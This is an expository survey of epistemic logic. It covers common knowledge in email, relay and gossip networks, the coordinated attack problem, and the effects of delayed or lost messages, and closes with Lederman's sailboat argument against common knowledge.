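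With telling, the order of the letters in a word makes no difference. It did with the emails, where after Alma's forward Bob knew that Clare knew of the message, but Clare didn't know that Bob did. Apt and colleagues prove that a group has common knowledge of a positive formula φ, one without negation, if K_w φ is true for even one word w that contains every member. So if Clare has told p to Alma and Bob together, and separately to Daniel, the level of p consists of all words over {Alma, Bob, Clare} and all words over {Clare, Daniel}.

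### Common knowledge without any message

Formulas with negation behave differently. Suppose Alma, Bob and Clare can speak only to all three at once, this is common knowledge, and Clare has not yet mentioned p. The three then have common knowledge that Bob doesn't know p, although nobody has sent anything. Clare can't tell Bob without also telling Alma, so everyone can see that she hasn't told him.

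This works only because they know the network. If they didn't, Alma would have to consider it possible that Clare had spoken to Bob alone. Apt and colleagues treat an unknown network as one in which any set of players might be a group. As long as players tell only their own facts, knowing the network doesn't affect which positive formulas are true.

### Relaying along a known line

Apt and colleagues then let players broadcast facts they have learned from others. They call this forwarding, but the new broadcast contains only the fact, so it is a relay. Every such broadcast must follow a chain of earlier broadcasts that starts with the fact's owner.

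Suppose four people can talk only to their neighbours on the line

Clare – Daniel – Alma – Bob,

and Clare's fact p travels all the way to Bob. If everyone has common knowledge of the line, Bob knows that Daniel knows p, because Alma could not have heard it from anybody else. If Bob doesn't know the line, Clare might have told Alma directly. The table compares this with three emails forwarded along the same line, where p stands for the fact that Clare sent the original.

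| Formula | Emails, forwarded | Relays, line known | Relays, line unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K_b K_a p | true | true | true |
| K_b K_c p | true | true | true |
| K_b K_d p | true | true | false |
| K_d K_b p | false | false | false |

On a known line, people learn as much about p from a relay as from a forward. Any state that contains Alma's broadcast to Bob must also contain Daniel's to Alma, and therefore Clare's to Daniel. So C_{a,b} C_{a,d} C_{c,d} p is true, which is the same nested common knowledge that three forwards would give.

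The last row shows how relaying differs from telling. Bob knows that Daniel knows p, but the two lack common knowledge of p because Daniel can't tell whether Alma has spoken to Bob. Relaying also removes some knowledge of what others don't know. If Clare tells Daniel a fact of her own on this line, she can be sure that Alma hasn't heard it when players tell only their own facts, but not when Daniel may relay it.

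### Two possible routes

Now Emma joins the network, and Clare can reach Alma through either Daniel or Emma. Bob still talks only to Alma. Clare tells Daniel, Daniel tells Alma, and Alma tells Bob.

Even if everyone knows the network, Bob can't work out whether p came through Daniel or Emma. He knows that at least one of them knows p, but he doesn't know this about either one in particular. Alma and Bob also have common knowledge that Daniel or Emma knows p, since Alma could not otherwise have passed it on. They have no common knowledge that Daniel knows p, or that Emma does, because Bob doesn't know either of these things.

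This cannot happen with telling, or with forwarded emails that have no blind copies. In both settings, a group that has common knowledge of a positive "or" statement also has common knowledge of at least one of its halves. A forwarded copy of Daniel's message would have shown his name.

However agents pass on facts, common knowledge of a positive formula φ in a group of two or more requires a broadcast of some fact that occurs in φ, either to the whole group or to a larger one that includes it. The deletion argument for emails proves this too, with one extra stage that deletes the facts in φ themselves once the broadcasts of them are gone. Each fact has only one owner, so some other member of the group can't tell whether it is true. The path ends in a state where every fact in φ is false, so φ is false there too, because it contains no negation.

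For a single fact p, the condition is also sufficient, so a group has common knowledge of p exactly when somebody has broadcast p to the whole group. Knowing the network therefore helps a group only with nested formulas such as K_b K_d p, not with getting common knowledge of p.

### Gossip by phone

In the logic of gossip, callers share all their secrets but don't mention who told them what, and there is no clock. Apt and Wojtczak (2017) prove in *Common Knowledge in a Logic of Gossips* that, under these conditions, a group of three or more has common knowledge only of formulas that are true after every possible sequence of calls.

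Some member of the group took no part in the last call, and can't tell the actual sequence of calls from the same sequence without it. Repeating this step removes the calls one by one until none are left. Each step can be reversed, so every sequence can be reached from every other. A formula that is false after one sequence is therefore not common knowledge after any sequence.

So three people never have common knowledge that Alma has Bob's secret, however often everybody calls. They do have common knowledge that each person has their own secret and, less obviously, that if Alma is the only other person with Bob's secret, then Bob has hers. She can only have got it from Bob directly, and he got hers in the same call. *Open Problems in a Logic of Gossips* concludes from the theorem that C_G φ and φ are equivalent for such groups. This is too strong, because "Alma has Bob's secret" is sometimes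 true but never common knowledge among three people. The theorem shows that C_G φ is always true exactly when φ is always true.

### What two callers gain

After a call, Alma and Bob have the same secrets, and they have common knowledge of which ones, because neither can confuse that call with one that ended with a different set of secrets.

Alma and Bob can have common knowledge even before anyone has called. Until they speak to each other, both know that they haven't spoken, each knows that the other knows this, and so on. They therefore have common knowledge that if Alma has Bob's secret, some third person has it too. A call between them would make this false if nobody else had Bob's secret.

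For positive formulas, though, a pair that hasn't spoken is no better off than a larger group. They have common knowledge only of what is always true. Four levels of knowledge are enough here because four steps lead from any sequence without a call between them to the state before any call:

1. Alma can't rule out a sequence in which Bob made all his calls before she received his secret.
2. In that sequence, Bob can't rule out that nobody has called since his own last call.
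3. Alma has then heard nothing that came from Bob, so she can't rule out that he made no calls.
4. If he made none, he can't rule out that nobody did.

More calls never make a positive formula false, so one that is true before any call is always true.

Three levels are not enough. Suppose Alma calls Clare, Bob calls Clare, and Alma calls Clare again. From the second call, in which she gets Bob's secret, Alma can tell that Bob has spoken to Clare since the first. Bob received Alma's secret then, so he knows that Alma had spoken to Clare. Hence Alma knows that Bob knows that Alma knows that Clare has Alma's secret. But they lack common knowledge of this, as the following path shows, with ac for a call between Alma and Clare:

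ac, bc, ac ∼_b ac, bc ∼_a ac ∼_b no calls.

### Deciding formulas about gossip

Apt and Wojtczak show how to decide whether a formula without nested common-knowledge operators is true after a given sequence of calls. For common knowledge in a group of three or more, this means deciding whether the formula inside the operator is always true. For a pair, infinitely many sequences may be reachable, but most of them differ only in calls where the callers learned no new secret. If such a call wasn't between the two members of the pair, at least one of them missed it, and deleting it doesn't change which secrets anyone knows. Each remaining call outside the pair gives somebody a new secret, which can happen at most n(n − 1) times with n agents, so only finitely many sequences need checking.

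They also show how to decide whether such a formula is always true, and whether a protocol that relies on such formulas always terminates. In their example, the agents are nodes of a connected network. An agent calls a neighbour if she has a secret and it is not common knowledge between them that the neighbour has it too. Each call reduces the number of such cases, so the calls eventually stop. By then neighbours have the same secrets, so everyone has all of them.

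The 2017 paper left open whether common knowledge in the logic of gossip is always equivalent to some finite word of K operators, and whether K_a K_b K_a K_b is enough for every pair. *Open Problems in a Logic of Gossips* repeats the general question. The examples from 2017 don't seem to rule out the fourfold version for formulas with negation or for pairs who have spoken, although *Open Problems in a Logic of Gossips* states that they do. In each example the pair has common knowledge, and K_a K_b K_a K_b φ is also true. The examples refute only the claim that such pairs have common knowledge of nothing but formulas that are always true.

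The 2019 list also includes finding a complete axiomatisation of the logic with common knowledge and determining how hard its formulas are to decide. None of the problems on the list seems to have been solved since. However, Van Ditmarsch and others made progress on nested individual knowledge in 2020, showing that the truth value of any formula about it stops changing after enough calls, and that the number of calls needed grows only polynomially with the number of agents.

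### Chains of messages

Chandy and Misra showed that agents who exchange one-to-one messages and have no clock can gain nested individual knowledge only through a chain of messages. If Clare doesn't know a fact φ at some moment, and later Alma knows that Bob knows that Clare knows φ (K_a K_b K_c φ), then a chain of messages must have run from Clare through Bob to Alma in between.

The proof again works by deletion. Say that an event leads to another if both happen to the same person and the first comes earlier, if the second is the receipt of a message sent in the first, or if a series of such links connects them. An event also counts as leading to itself. Now take everything that has happened since the earlier moment and delete in three rounds:

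- Delete every event that led to nothing at Alma's end. She can't tell the difference.
- From what remains, delete every event that led to nothing at Bob's end. He can't tell the difference.
- Do the same for Clare.

Any event that survives led to an event at Clare's end, which led to one at Bob's, which led to one at Alma's, and these events form a chain of the required kind. If there was no such chain, no event survives, and the path leads back to the moment when Clare didn't know φ. In that case, K_a K_b K_c φ was false.

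The messages in the chain don't have to mention φ. Chandy and Misra describe five processes p, q, r, s and t in a row that pass a single token back and forth between neighbours, starting at p. When r holds the token, r knows that q knows that p doesn't have it, since the token had to come through q. It also knows that s knows that t doesn't have it, even if s and t have never received a message. As on the line from Clare to Bob, the processes can infer what the messages leave out because they know the network.

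Losing nested knowledge also takes a chain of messages, but in the opposite direction. If r knows that q knows that p doesn't have the token, and q later stops knowing it, then a chain must have run from r to q. Here r has to hand the token back before q can pass it to p.

Chandy and Misra use these results to derive lower bounds on the number of messages that certain tasks need. For instance, an algorithm that detects when another computation has finished must in general send at least as many messages as that computation did. They also show that processes in their model can neither gain nor lose common knowledge. Each event happens at a single process, so even in a group of two, at least one process does not observe it, just as at least one person in a group of three misses every two-person phone call.

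### Which levels can arise

The theorem about chains implies that, in a word without immediate repeats, each letter after the first needs its own message to link it to the one before. If a fact was false at the start and people have since exchanged N messages, K_w can therefore hold of it only for such words of at most N + 1 letters. This fits Parikh's report of earlier work with Paul Krasucki, which found that communication without a clock or any limit on delay creates only finite levels of knowledge. Broadcasts create infinite levels, but broadcasts to n people cannot give n + 1 people common knowledge of any non-trivial formula.

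Because a level has finitely many minimal missing words, a machine with a fixed amount of memory can read a word letter by letter and decide whether it belongs to the level. There are only countably many such machines, and so only countably many levels, although there are uncountably many sets of words.

Parikh and Pacuit found that belief, unlike knowledge, has uncountably many possible levels. Parikh calls this curious, since knowledge formally differs from rational belief only in that it must be true. Without that condition, one can no longer drop letters from a word, since Alma can believe that Bob believes p when he doesn't.

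### What each further level costs

Since no finite number of ordinary calls gives a larger group common knowledge, one can ask how many calls each level of "everyone knows" takes. For n ≥ 4 people, Herzig and Maffre, in *How to share knowledge by gossiping*, prove that the minimum for k levels is

(k + 1)(n − 2),

so each further level adds n − 2 calls to the 2n − 4 that spread the secrets. The callers must then tell each other what they know about other people's knowledge, as well as the secrets. For four people, repeating the familiar schedule is enough.

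| Calls, in order | What everyone knows afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Alma–Bob, Clare–Daniel, Alma–Clare, Bob–Daniel | all the secrets |
| Alma–Bob, Clare–Daniel | that everyone knows all the secrets |
| Alma–Clare, Bob–Daniel | that everyone knows that everyone knows all the secrets |

After the first four calls, Alma knows that she and Clare have every secret, and Bob knows that he and Daniel do. Alma and Bob tell each other this in the fifth call, and Clare and Daniel do the same in the sixth.

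For larger groups, Herzig and Maffre's method gives two people fixed roles. In each round, the first calls all but one of the others in turn, and the second calls the one left over, who is different each time. The first two rounds spread the secrets, and every later round adds a level. By contrast, Ben-Zvi and Moses show in *On Interactive Knowledge with Bounded Communication* that if messages have known limits on delivery time and agents always pass on everything they know, a group can reach only a bounded number of levels without common knowledge.

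Cooper, Herzig and colleagues (2016), in *Simple epistemic planning*, extend the problem to networks in which only some pairs can call each other, one-way messages and parallel calls. They also consider negative goals, which require certain agents not to learn certain secrets. Deciding whether some sequence of calls meets a mix of positive and negative goals is NP-complete, but it takes only polynomial time when all the goals are positive.

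Van Ditmarsch and Gattinger (2024) prove in *You can only be lucky once* that people who exchange only secrets cannot reach a state where everyone knows that everyone knows that everyone knows all the secrets. They can reach a state where everyone knows that everyone knows all the secrets, but for n people this takes at least n − 2 + n(n − 1)/2 calls, because in general people find out that somebody has every secret only by calling them.

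| People | Calls if they also pass on what they know about others | Calls if they exchange only secrets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 10 | 24 | 53 |
| 100 | 294 | 5,048 |

The numbers are the minimum for everyone to know that everyone knows all the secrets. It takes only 2n − 3 calls for one person to know this.

Callers usually have to call somebody to find out whether that person has every secret, but there are exceptions, which van Ditmarsch and Gattinger call lucky calls. In their model, callers compare their secrets before pooling them, so each learns how many the other already had. Suppose the calls are Alma–Bob, Clare–Daniel, Bob–Daniel, Alma–Daniel and Alma–Clare. In the fourth call, Alma finds that Daniel already has every secret. Whoever gave him the last of them must have them all too, but that could be Bob or Clare, much as Bob could not tell whether p had come through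 Daniel or Emma. When Alma calls Clare and finds that she has only two secrets, Alma can tell that it was Bob. Clare gets the rest in the same call, so Alma now knows that all four have everything, although she hasn't spoken to Bob since the first call. Most of the paper is a proof that lucky calls never lower the minimum number of calls or make the third level possible.

In other protocols, agents choose their own calls. *Everyone Knows that Everyone Knows* (2020) studies protocols of this kind in which agents stop making calls, or even answering them, once they know that everyone has all the secrets.

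All these results assume that callers repeat every secret correctly. *Self-Correcting Gossip Protocols* (2026) drops that assumption and determines which goals a simple protocol can still reach if at most one transmission goes wrong. Agents can detect conflicting reports and sometimes learn the correct value of a secret without calling its owner, by reasoning about who could have told whom what. The paper leaves calls without a shared clock and cases with more than one error to future work.

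## Delayed and lost messages

In Sietsma and Apt's framework, every email reaches all its recipients at once, and everybody takes this for granted, so Clare, Alma and Daniel have common knowledge of m as soon as Clare sends it. Real messages can get lost or take an uncertain time to arrive. Either possibility can prevent common knowledge, even when every message arrives promptly.

### The two generals

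The standard example is the coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray put into its usual form in 1978. Two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy-held valley. They will win if they attack at the same time, but either would lose alone, so neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by messenger. The trip normally takes an hour, and a messenger may get lost or be captured, but on this night every messenger gets through.

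General A sends the message "Let's attack at dawn", and B receives it. A doesn't know whether it has arrived, and B would not attack without it, so A won't attack yet. B therefore sends a confirmation, which A receives. Now B doesn't know whether the confirmation has arrived, and knows that A won't attack without it. A can confirm the confirmation, but then A again doesn't know whether the last message has arrived.

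To prove that the generals can never attack, suppose some protocol lets them, and take the smallest number of delivered messages after which they do. This number can't be zero, because B would not have heard of any plan. The sender of the last message doesn't know whether it arrived, so he would attack even if it hadn't. Since the generals only ever attack together, the other would attack too. They would therefore attack after one fewer delivered message, which is a contradiction.

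Halpern and Moses explain the result by proving that generals who attack must have common knowledge that they are attacking. Each general knows when he is attacking, and the protocol never lets one attack without the other.

Each delivered message adds only one level of knowledge. The first lets B know of A's plan, and the confirmation lets A know that B knows. The generals can reach E_G^k for any k if enough messages arrive, but no k is enough for an attack. In the muddy children puzzle, by contrast, some finite level always suffices.

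### Why unreliable messages never create common knowledge

Halpern and Moses's theorem covers any system in which message delivery is uncertain in two ways. At any moment, it is possible that no more messages will ever arrive. And an agent who has received nothing since some moment can't rule out that nobody else has received anything since then either.

In such a system, a group of two or more has common knowledge of a fact at a given time only if it would also have had it then if no message had arrived. The proof deletes messages one at a time, starting with the last to arrive. Some member of the group didn't receive that message and has received nothing since, so that member can't tell the actual history from one in which the message never arrived. When a member can't tell two histories apart, the group has common knowledge of the fact in both or in neither. Repeating this argument removes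 all the messages.

If no message arrives, neither general attacks, so the generals don't have common knowledge that they are attacking. By the theorem, they never gain this common knowledge, however many messages arrive. If a protocol never lets a general attack alone, neither general ever attacks under it.

Groups can still have common knowledge that doesn't depend on messages. If everyone can see the same clock, at five o'clock they have common knowledge that it is five o'clock. Guaranteed delivery doesn't let a group gain common knowledge through messages if there is no limit on how long delivery may take, because the proof uses only the second of the two conditions, which such systems also satisfy.

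Suppose the generals ask only that if one of them attacks, the other attacks sooner or later. Halpern and Moses prove that this is also impossible when messages can get lost. They point out that real generals would probably settle for a high probability of attacking together, which they can have if losses happen by chance. For example, if each messenger independently has an even chance of getting through, A can send twenty and attack at dawn. B attacks if at least one arrives, so the risk that A fights alone is less than one in a million.

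### Unread mail

An email that a spam filter hides or that its recipients don't read has the same effect on their knowledge as a lost one. If anyone might leave any email unread without the others noticing, the theorem about unreliable messages applies. Clare's open email to Alma and Daniel then no longer gives the three of them common knowledge of m. If Alma replies and Clare reads the reply, Clare learns that Alma has read the original email, but Alma doesn't know whether Clare has read the reply.

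Sietsma's second logic of email has two knowledge operators for this case. A person has potential knowledge of a message once somebody has sent it to her, and definitive knowledge once she has replied to it or forwarded it. After Clare's email, Alma and Daniel both have potential knowledge of m. Alma gains definitive knowledge when she forwards m to Bob, but Daniel has only potential knowledge unless he replies to m or forwards it.

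One use Sietsma has in mind is finding out how a secret leaked from a company whose staff exchange tens of thousands of emails a day. Everyone who could have known the secret has potential knowledge of it, and those who can't deny having known it have definitive knowledge. This distinction doesn't solve the generals' problem, though, because the general who received the latest message has only potential knowledge of it.

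### Attacking on a random number

Generals who accept a small chance of disagreeing can do better than never attacking, even if the enemy chooses which messengers to stop. Varghese and Lynch published an algorithm for this in 1996. In *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026) explain how the algorithm relates to knowledge.

The generals are now machines that exchange messages in R rounds. Each starts with 0 (don't attack) or 1 (attack) and must decide on 0 or 1 at the end. If any machine starts with 0, all must decide 0. If all start with 1 and every message arrives, all must decide 1. In all other cases they may disagree, but only with a small probability. An adversary fixes the starting values and the lost messages in advance, without seeing the machines' random choices.

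One machine picks a number k between 1 and R at random and includes it in its messages. Each machine tracks its *information level*, which is 0 until it has heard, directly or indirectly, from all the others. From then on, its level is one more than the lowest level it knows the others to have reached. At the end, a machine decides 1 if it knows that everyone started with 1 and its level is at least k. Two machines' levels never differ by more than one, so they can disagree for only one value of k, which comes up with probability 1/R.

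Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that information levels are levels of nested knowledge. If φ states what each machine started with, and E means that all the machines know, then machine i has level n exactly when K_i E^{n−1} φ is true and K_i E^n φ is false. Since no finite depth of knowledge guarantees a coordinated attack, the algorithm uses a depth that the adversary can't predict.

They also prove that no algorithm can keep the worst-case probability of disagreement below 1/R, which improves on Varghese and Lynch's lower bound of 1/(R + 1). The argument is easiest to follow for two machines that both start with 1. Let δ be the algorithm's worst-case probability of disagreement.

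- If no message arrives, each machine has to allow for the other having started with 0, so both certainly decide 0.
- Suppose messages arrive in the first i + 1 rounds and then stop. The first machine can't tell whether its last message got through. If it didn't, the second machine has the same information as if messages had stopped after round i.
- In that case the first machine's probability of deciding 1 is at most δ higher than the second's. Each extra round of messages therefore raises the probability by at most δ.

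If all R rounds succeed, the machines must decide 1 with certainty, so Rδ is at least 1. The first step relies on the rule that a single starting value of 0 forces every machine to decide 0. If the rule applied only when every machine started with 0, the probability at that step could be as high as δ, and the argument would show only that δ is at least 1/(R + 1). The theorem as printed covers every pattern of starting values and losses, but the proof concerns only the worst one. The printed claim is too strong, because machines never disagree when any of them starts with 0.

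Getting the risk down to one in a thousand therefore takes a thousand rounds. If at least one message is sure to get through in every round, the lower limit on the risk shrinks by a factor of three with each round, though Lehnherr and Rajsbaum don't give an algorithm that attains it.

### Certain delivery at an uncertain time

Now suppose that every message arrives within some time limit. Alma sends Bob a message m that doesn't mention the time. It reaches him either at once or after exactly ε seconds, and they have common knowledge of this.

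Suppose Alma sends m at time 0. She can't be sure that Bob has it until time ε, so K_a K_b m is true from then on. If Bob receives m at time ε, he can't rule out that Alma has only just sent it and that it arrived at once, in which case she wouldn't be sure that he had it until time 2ε. Since Alma can't rule out that Bob received m at time ε, K_a K_b K_a K_b m becomes true only at 2ε. Each further "Alma knows that Bob knows" takes another ε.

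The states can again be arranged in a path. Let [s, r] be the state in which Alma sends m at time s and Bob receives it at time r. At any moment before 3ε,

[0, 0] ∼_a [0, ε] ∼_b [ε, ε] ∼_a [ε, 2ε] ∼_b [2ε, 2ε] ∼_a [2ε, 3ε] ∼_b [3ε, 3ε],

and in the last state Alma hasn't sent m yet. The path gets longer as time passes, but at every moment some path of this kind leads to a state without m. So Alma and Bob never have common knowledge of m. The size of ε makes no difference. If it is a nanosecond, then after a minute they have sixty billion levels of "Alma knows that Bob knows" and still no common knowledge.

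Uncertainty about the delay, not the delay itself, prevents common knowledge. If m always took exactly ε to arrive, Alma and Bob would have common knowledge of it at time ε. When the delay is uncertain, a shared clock together with a time stamp solves the problem. A shared clock alone does not, because all the states on the path can have the same clock time. Suppose Alma writes "I am sending this at time t", followed by m, and let ψ be the statement that she has sent this message and the clock reads t + ε or later. Whenever ψ is true, both of them know it, so by the induction rule they have common knowledge of m at time t + ε. Even if Bob got the message earlier, they must wait until the latest time it could have arrived.

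A time stamp isn't enough for common knowledge without a shared clock. If Bob's watch may be slow, a message that took one second looks the same to him as one that took two. Gonczarowski and Moses prove that two people with such watches gain no new common knowledge even if they write back and forth forever. They may learn how long a round trip takes, but not how that time divides between the two directions.

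### Networks with a clock and known limits

Ben-Zvi and Moses study networks with a shared clock and known limits on delivery times, so an agent can learn something from not receiving a message. For example, Alma might send Bob a message every minute until she learns some fact, with each message taking at most five minutes to arrive. If a message has not arrived five minutes after it was due to be sent, Bob knows that she has learned the fact.

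Common knowledge of an unpredictable event requires a *pivot*, one agent at one moment whose information was sure to reach every member of the group by now. News of the event may reach the pivot sooner than the delay limits guarantee, but from the pivot onward only the guaranteed delivery times count. In the following example, news travels only along the arrows, everyone constantly passes on all they know, and Clare learns of an event e at minute 0.

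```
Clare, minute 0
      |
      |   may take up to 10 minutes; this time takes 3
      v
Daniel, minute 3   (the pivot)
      |
      +-- may take up to 2 minutes --> Alma: sure to know by minute 5
      |
      +-- may take up to 9 minutes --> Bob:  sure to know by minute 12

(this time hears at minute 4)
```

Alma and Bob first have common knowledge of e at minute 12. If Clare's message had taken the full ten minutes, they would not have had it until minute 19.

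Nested knowledge requires less. For K_b K_a e, news from some earlier moment must have reached Bob and been sure to reach Alma by now. Bob hears from Daniel at minute 4 and knows that Alma will have heard by minute 5, so K_b K_a e is true from minute 5. Alma can't be sure before minute 12 that Bob knows e.

These differences determine which joint actions are possible in response to e, and when.

| Task | Knowledge it requires | Earliest time the last person can act |
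| --- | --- | --- |
| Alma acts, and Bob acts no earlier than she does | K_b K_a e | minute 5 |
| Bob acts, and Alma acts no earlier than he does | K_a K_b e | minute 12 |
| Both act in the same minute | common knowledge of e | minute 12 |

When whole groups must act in turn, like the rebels in Judea, each group needs its own pivot, and news must pass from each pivot to the next.

Ben-Zvi and Moses prove that these structures are also sufficient if, as in the example, everyone constantly passes on everything they know. Daniel writes to Alma and Bob separately, yet they end up with common knowledge, which would be impossible in the email framework. It is possible here because of the clock, the limits, and the fact that everybody knows Daniel always passes on his news.

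Under the same policy, if n people reach (n − 1)(d − 1) + 2 levels of "everyone knows" about an event d time steps after it happens, they have common knowledge of it. One level fewer may not be enough. Under other policies, people can reach any number of levels within a single round without having common knowledge.

### The Halpern–Moses paradox

Real systems do not have perfectly synchronised clocks or exactly known delivery times. Halpern and Moses say that such systems have *temporal imprecision*. At any moment, the group has two members i and j for whom there is a possible state where i has the information she has now and j has the information he will have one step later.

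This rules out any new common knowledge. Suppose the group lacks common knowledge of a fact now. In the possible state just described, i has the same information as now, so the group lacks common knowledge there too. Since j has the same information there as he will have one step later, the group will also lack common knowledge one step later. The same argument applies to every later moment.

The conclusion applies to people as well as machines. Two people who shake hands on a deal don't perceive the handshake at exactly the same instant. Gonczarowski and Moses add that when a video call ends, the participants have no common knowledge of any idea that came up during it, because internet delays fluctuate. Yet people constantly make agreements and coordinate their actions, which seems to require common knowledge. The economist Stephen Morris called this a paradox.

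One reply is to model time more coarsely, as Fagin and colleagues illustrate with the muddy children puzzle. A model that counts time in minutes is adequate if the behaviour of interest is also correct in the model with finer time steps.

Another reply is that people can safely act as if they had common knowledge. Suppose Alma believes that she and Bob have common knowledge of m as soon as she sends it, and Bob believes this as soon as he receives it. Alma is wrong for up to ε seconds, but she will never see anything that reveals this. Halpern and Moses call such beliefs *internally knowledge consistent*: there is a set of possible histories in which all the beliefs are true, and any information an agent could ever have, she could also have in one of those histories. Here, those are the histories in which m arrives at once. If Alma and Bob shared a clock and Bob replied with the time he received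 m, Alma might find out that it had arrived late, and the beliefs would no longer be internally knowledge consistent.

Acting in this way is risky while the belief is still false. For example, copies of a database on different machines record a new transaction at slightly different times. Anyone who consults two copies when only one has recorded the transaction can get contradictory answers, and engineers have to make sure that this does no harm.

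### Weaker kinds of common knowledge

A third reply is that most tasks don't require people to act at exactly the same instant. If messages always arrive within ε, General A can send the order and attack immediately, and General B can attack when the order arrives, at most ε later. This looser coordination requires only a weaker form of common knowledge.

Common knowledge of φ is the largest solution of the equation x ↔ E_G(φ ∧ x). Replacing E_G with a weaker condition and again taking the largest solution gives the following variants.

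| Variant | Condition in place of E_G | What it suffices for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ε-common knowledge | Each member knows it at some point in an interval of length ε that includes the present | Actions at most ε apart |
| Eventual common knowledge | Each member knows it at some time, past, present or future | Actions such that if one member acts, all do sooner or later |
| Time-stamped common knowledge | Each member knows it when her own clock reads T | Actions at the same clock reading, or in the same phase of a protocol |
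| Concurrent common knowledge | Each member knows that it is true in some consistent cut that includes her present state | Agreement in systems without clocks or time limits, such as on a joint snapshot |

A broadcast that reaches every member of a group within an interval of length ε produces ε-common knowledge, but ε-common knowledge does not satisfy the truth principle. If a lamp goes on halfway through the interval, each member may know at the start that it is off and at the end that it is on, so the condition for ε-common knowledge can hold for both a fact and its negation.

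Eventual common knowledge requires only that delivery is certain, with no time limit. For this notion, the fixed point and the infinite list can differ. If the generals' messengers happen to get through every time, and the generals confirm each other's confirmations forever, then for every k, everyone eventually knows that everyone eventually knows, k times over, that A favours an attack. But the generals still lack eventual common knowledge of it, because they could have it only if they would also have had it with no messenger arriving. The fixed-point equation requires everyone to know the whole situation at some time, and neither general ever does.

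Alma and Bob can have time-stamped common knowledge of m if messages take at most five minutes, their clocks differ by at most one minute, and both facts are common knowledge. Suppose Alma writes "It is noon on my clock" and adds m. When either clock reads 12:06, its owner knows that the message has arrived. They therefore have time-stamped common knowledge of m for 12:06, although their clocks may reach 12:06 at different moments. Halpern and Moses show that time-stamped common knowledge is ordinary common knowledge if the clocks always agree, and that it implies ε-common knowledge if they are never more than ε apart.

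In 1992, Prakash Panangaden and Kim Taylor introduced concurrent common knowledge, a variant of common knowledge based on consistent cuts. A consistent cut picks one moment from each agent's history so that if a message has arrived by its recipient's moment, the sender had sent it by their own moment. Without clocks, no agent can tell whether these moments were simultaneous. This makes the variant suitable for tasks such as recording the state of a whole network so that it can restart from there after a failure.

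### Tying common knowledge to events

Gonczarowski and Moses attach each person's knowledge to an event instead of a moment. They use an example where ordinary common knowledge comes too late. Two generals want to attack at sundown, and each needs at least an hour to prepare. Around noon, one of them learns that conditions will be good and sends an emissary, who is sure to arrive but may take between one and two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock, so they don't have common knowledge of the good conditions before sundown. But the first general can start preparing when the emissary leaves and the second when he arrives, and both will be ready in time.

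Under the new definition, the generals do have common knowledge, the first when sending the emissary and the second when receiving him. These two events *co-occur*, meaning that in every possible history either both happen or neither does. Gonczarowski and Moses prove that such events give people common knowledge of what they imply if and only if the events co-occur.

The events can be far apart in time. The paper mentions the film *Back to the Future Part II*, in which a courier company delivers a letter seventy years after Doc Brown sent it from 1885. If delivery was certain, Doc Brown when he sends the letter and Marty McFly when he receives it have common knowledge of its contents in the new sense.

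The new definition does for this pattern of reasoning what common knowledge is supposed to do. Gonczarowski and Moses use it to recover a version of Aumann's theorem that people with the same prior beliefs cannot agree to disagree. The definition doesn't remove the need for simultaneity when people have to act at the same instant. The generals attack together because both can see the sun go down, and the emissary only has to arrive early enough. The new definition also doesn't help when messages can get lost, as in the electronic mail game, because sending and receiving then don't co-occur.

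### Is one-way communication to blame?

Borrill (2026), in *What Distributed Computing Got Wrong*, accepts that the theorem about the generals is valid but argues that it describes a design choice, not a law of nature. The model assumes one-way messages that may not arrive. If the basic unit of communication were a two-way transaction that completes for both sides or for neither, a completed transaction would be common knowledge, and no chain of confirmations would be needed. Borrill works on a network design based on this idea.

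The first part of this is right, as the handshake example shows, but such a transaction is difficult to build. Each end of a cable has to record in its own memory that the transaction is complete, and it gets information about the other end only from signals that reach it. If the cable can fail at any moment, the two ends are in the same position as the generals. By the result about attacking sooner or later, a protocol that can complete a transaction cannot guarantee that whenever one end records completion, the other eventually will too.

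In Borrill's design, every frame of data also acknowledges earlier ones, but the latest frame remains unacknowledged. The paper asserts that there is no state in which only one side has completed, but doesn't explain how the hardware would prevent it. Its other example, an operation that swaps two values in a computer's memory, works because the processors share that memory, whereas two machines at opposite ends of a cable have no such shared record.

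Two-way communication wouldn't get around temporal imprecision either, because the argument from temporal imprecision requires only that one agent can't tell whether another is already a step ahead.

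## Whether people have common knowledge and need it

The agents so far have reasoned perfectly and known exactly what each message could reveal. Real people do not, and a single path to a state where φ is false makes C_G φ false.

One old objection is that a finite mind cannot hold infinitely many beliefs, so no one can know every level of common knowledge. The philosopher Harvey Lederman, in *Uncommon Knowledge* (2017), finds this objection weak because people already know infinitely many things. For every number n above zero, they know that there are not exactly n unicorns. One simple belief, that there are no unicorns, accounts for all of these, and something similar might account for all the levels of common knowledge. Lederman's own objection would apply even to people with unlimited mental capacity.

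### The sailboat argument

The argument uses the two game-show contestants, Roman and Columba, who each have a button and are looking at a 300 cm mast. If the mast is taller than 100 cm and both press, each wins $1,000. Anyone who presses alone, or presses when the mast is 100 cm or shorter, pays $100.

Lederman's target is the view that whatever is out in the open among ideal reasoners is common knowledge among them, provided it is also out in the open that they are ideal. Lewis, Barwise and nearly everyone else who has written on the subject accept some form of this. In the story, the hosts have publicly announced that both contestants are ideal reasoners and have taught them how reliable human eyesight is. On the view under attack, the contestants therefore have common knowledge of three things:

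1. Each contestant knows whatever follows from what she knows, at least for the statements that the argument uses.
2. If the mast looks r cm tall to one contestant, then for all that contestant knows, it is r cm tall.
3. If the mast looks r cm tall to one contestant, then for all that contestant knows, it looks 0.97r cm tall to the other.

The third premise depends on how well people judge heights. Lederman assumes that when two objects differ in height by 3%, people can tell which is taller 80% of the time, which is close to what experiments find. Somebody who is right only 80% of the time doesn't know the answer. So if the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman, then for all he knows it is 291 cm tall and looks 291 cm tall to Columba.

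If it did look 291 cm tall to her, then for all she knew it would look about 282 cm tall to Roman. Each further step lowers the apparent height by another 3%. After 37 steps we reach a possibility in which the mast looks 300 × 0.97^37 ≈ 97.2 cm tall to one of them, and by the second premise it could then really be that short. The 38th level of "everyone knows that the mast is taller than 100 cm" is therefore false, although the fact is in plain view.

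Each step relies on one contestant not knowing the other's mind. Both contestants can know their own minds perfectly, and Lederman notes that the premises are consistent even with S5. The argument resembles the Halpern–Moses paradox, with differences in perception in place of uncertain delays. But it starts from premises about what people know, not from a model of time, so choosing a coarser model answers it only if one also says which premise is false.

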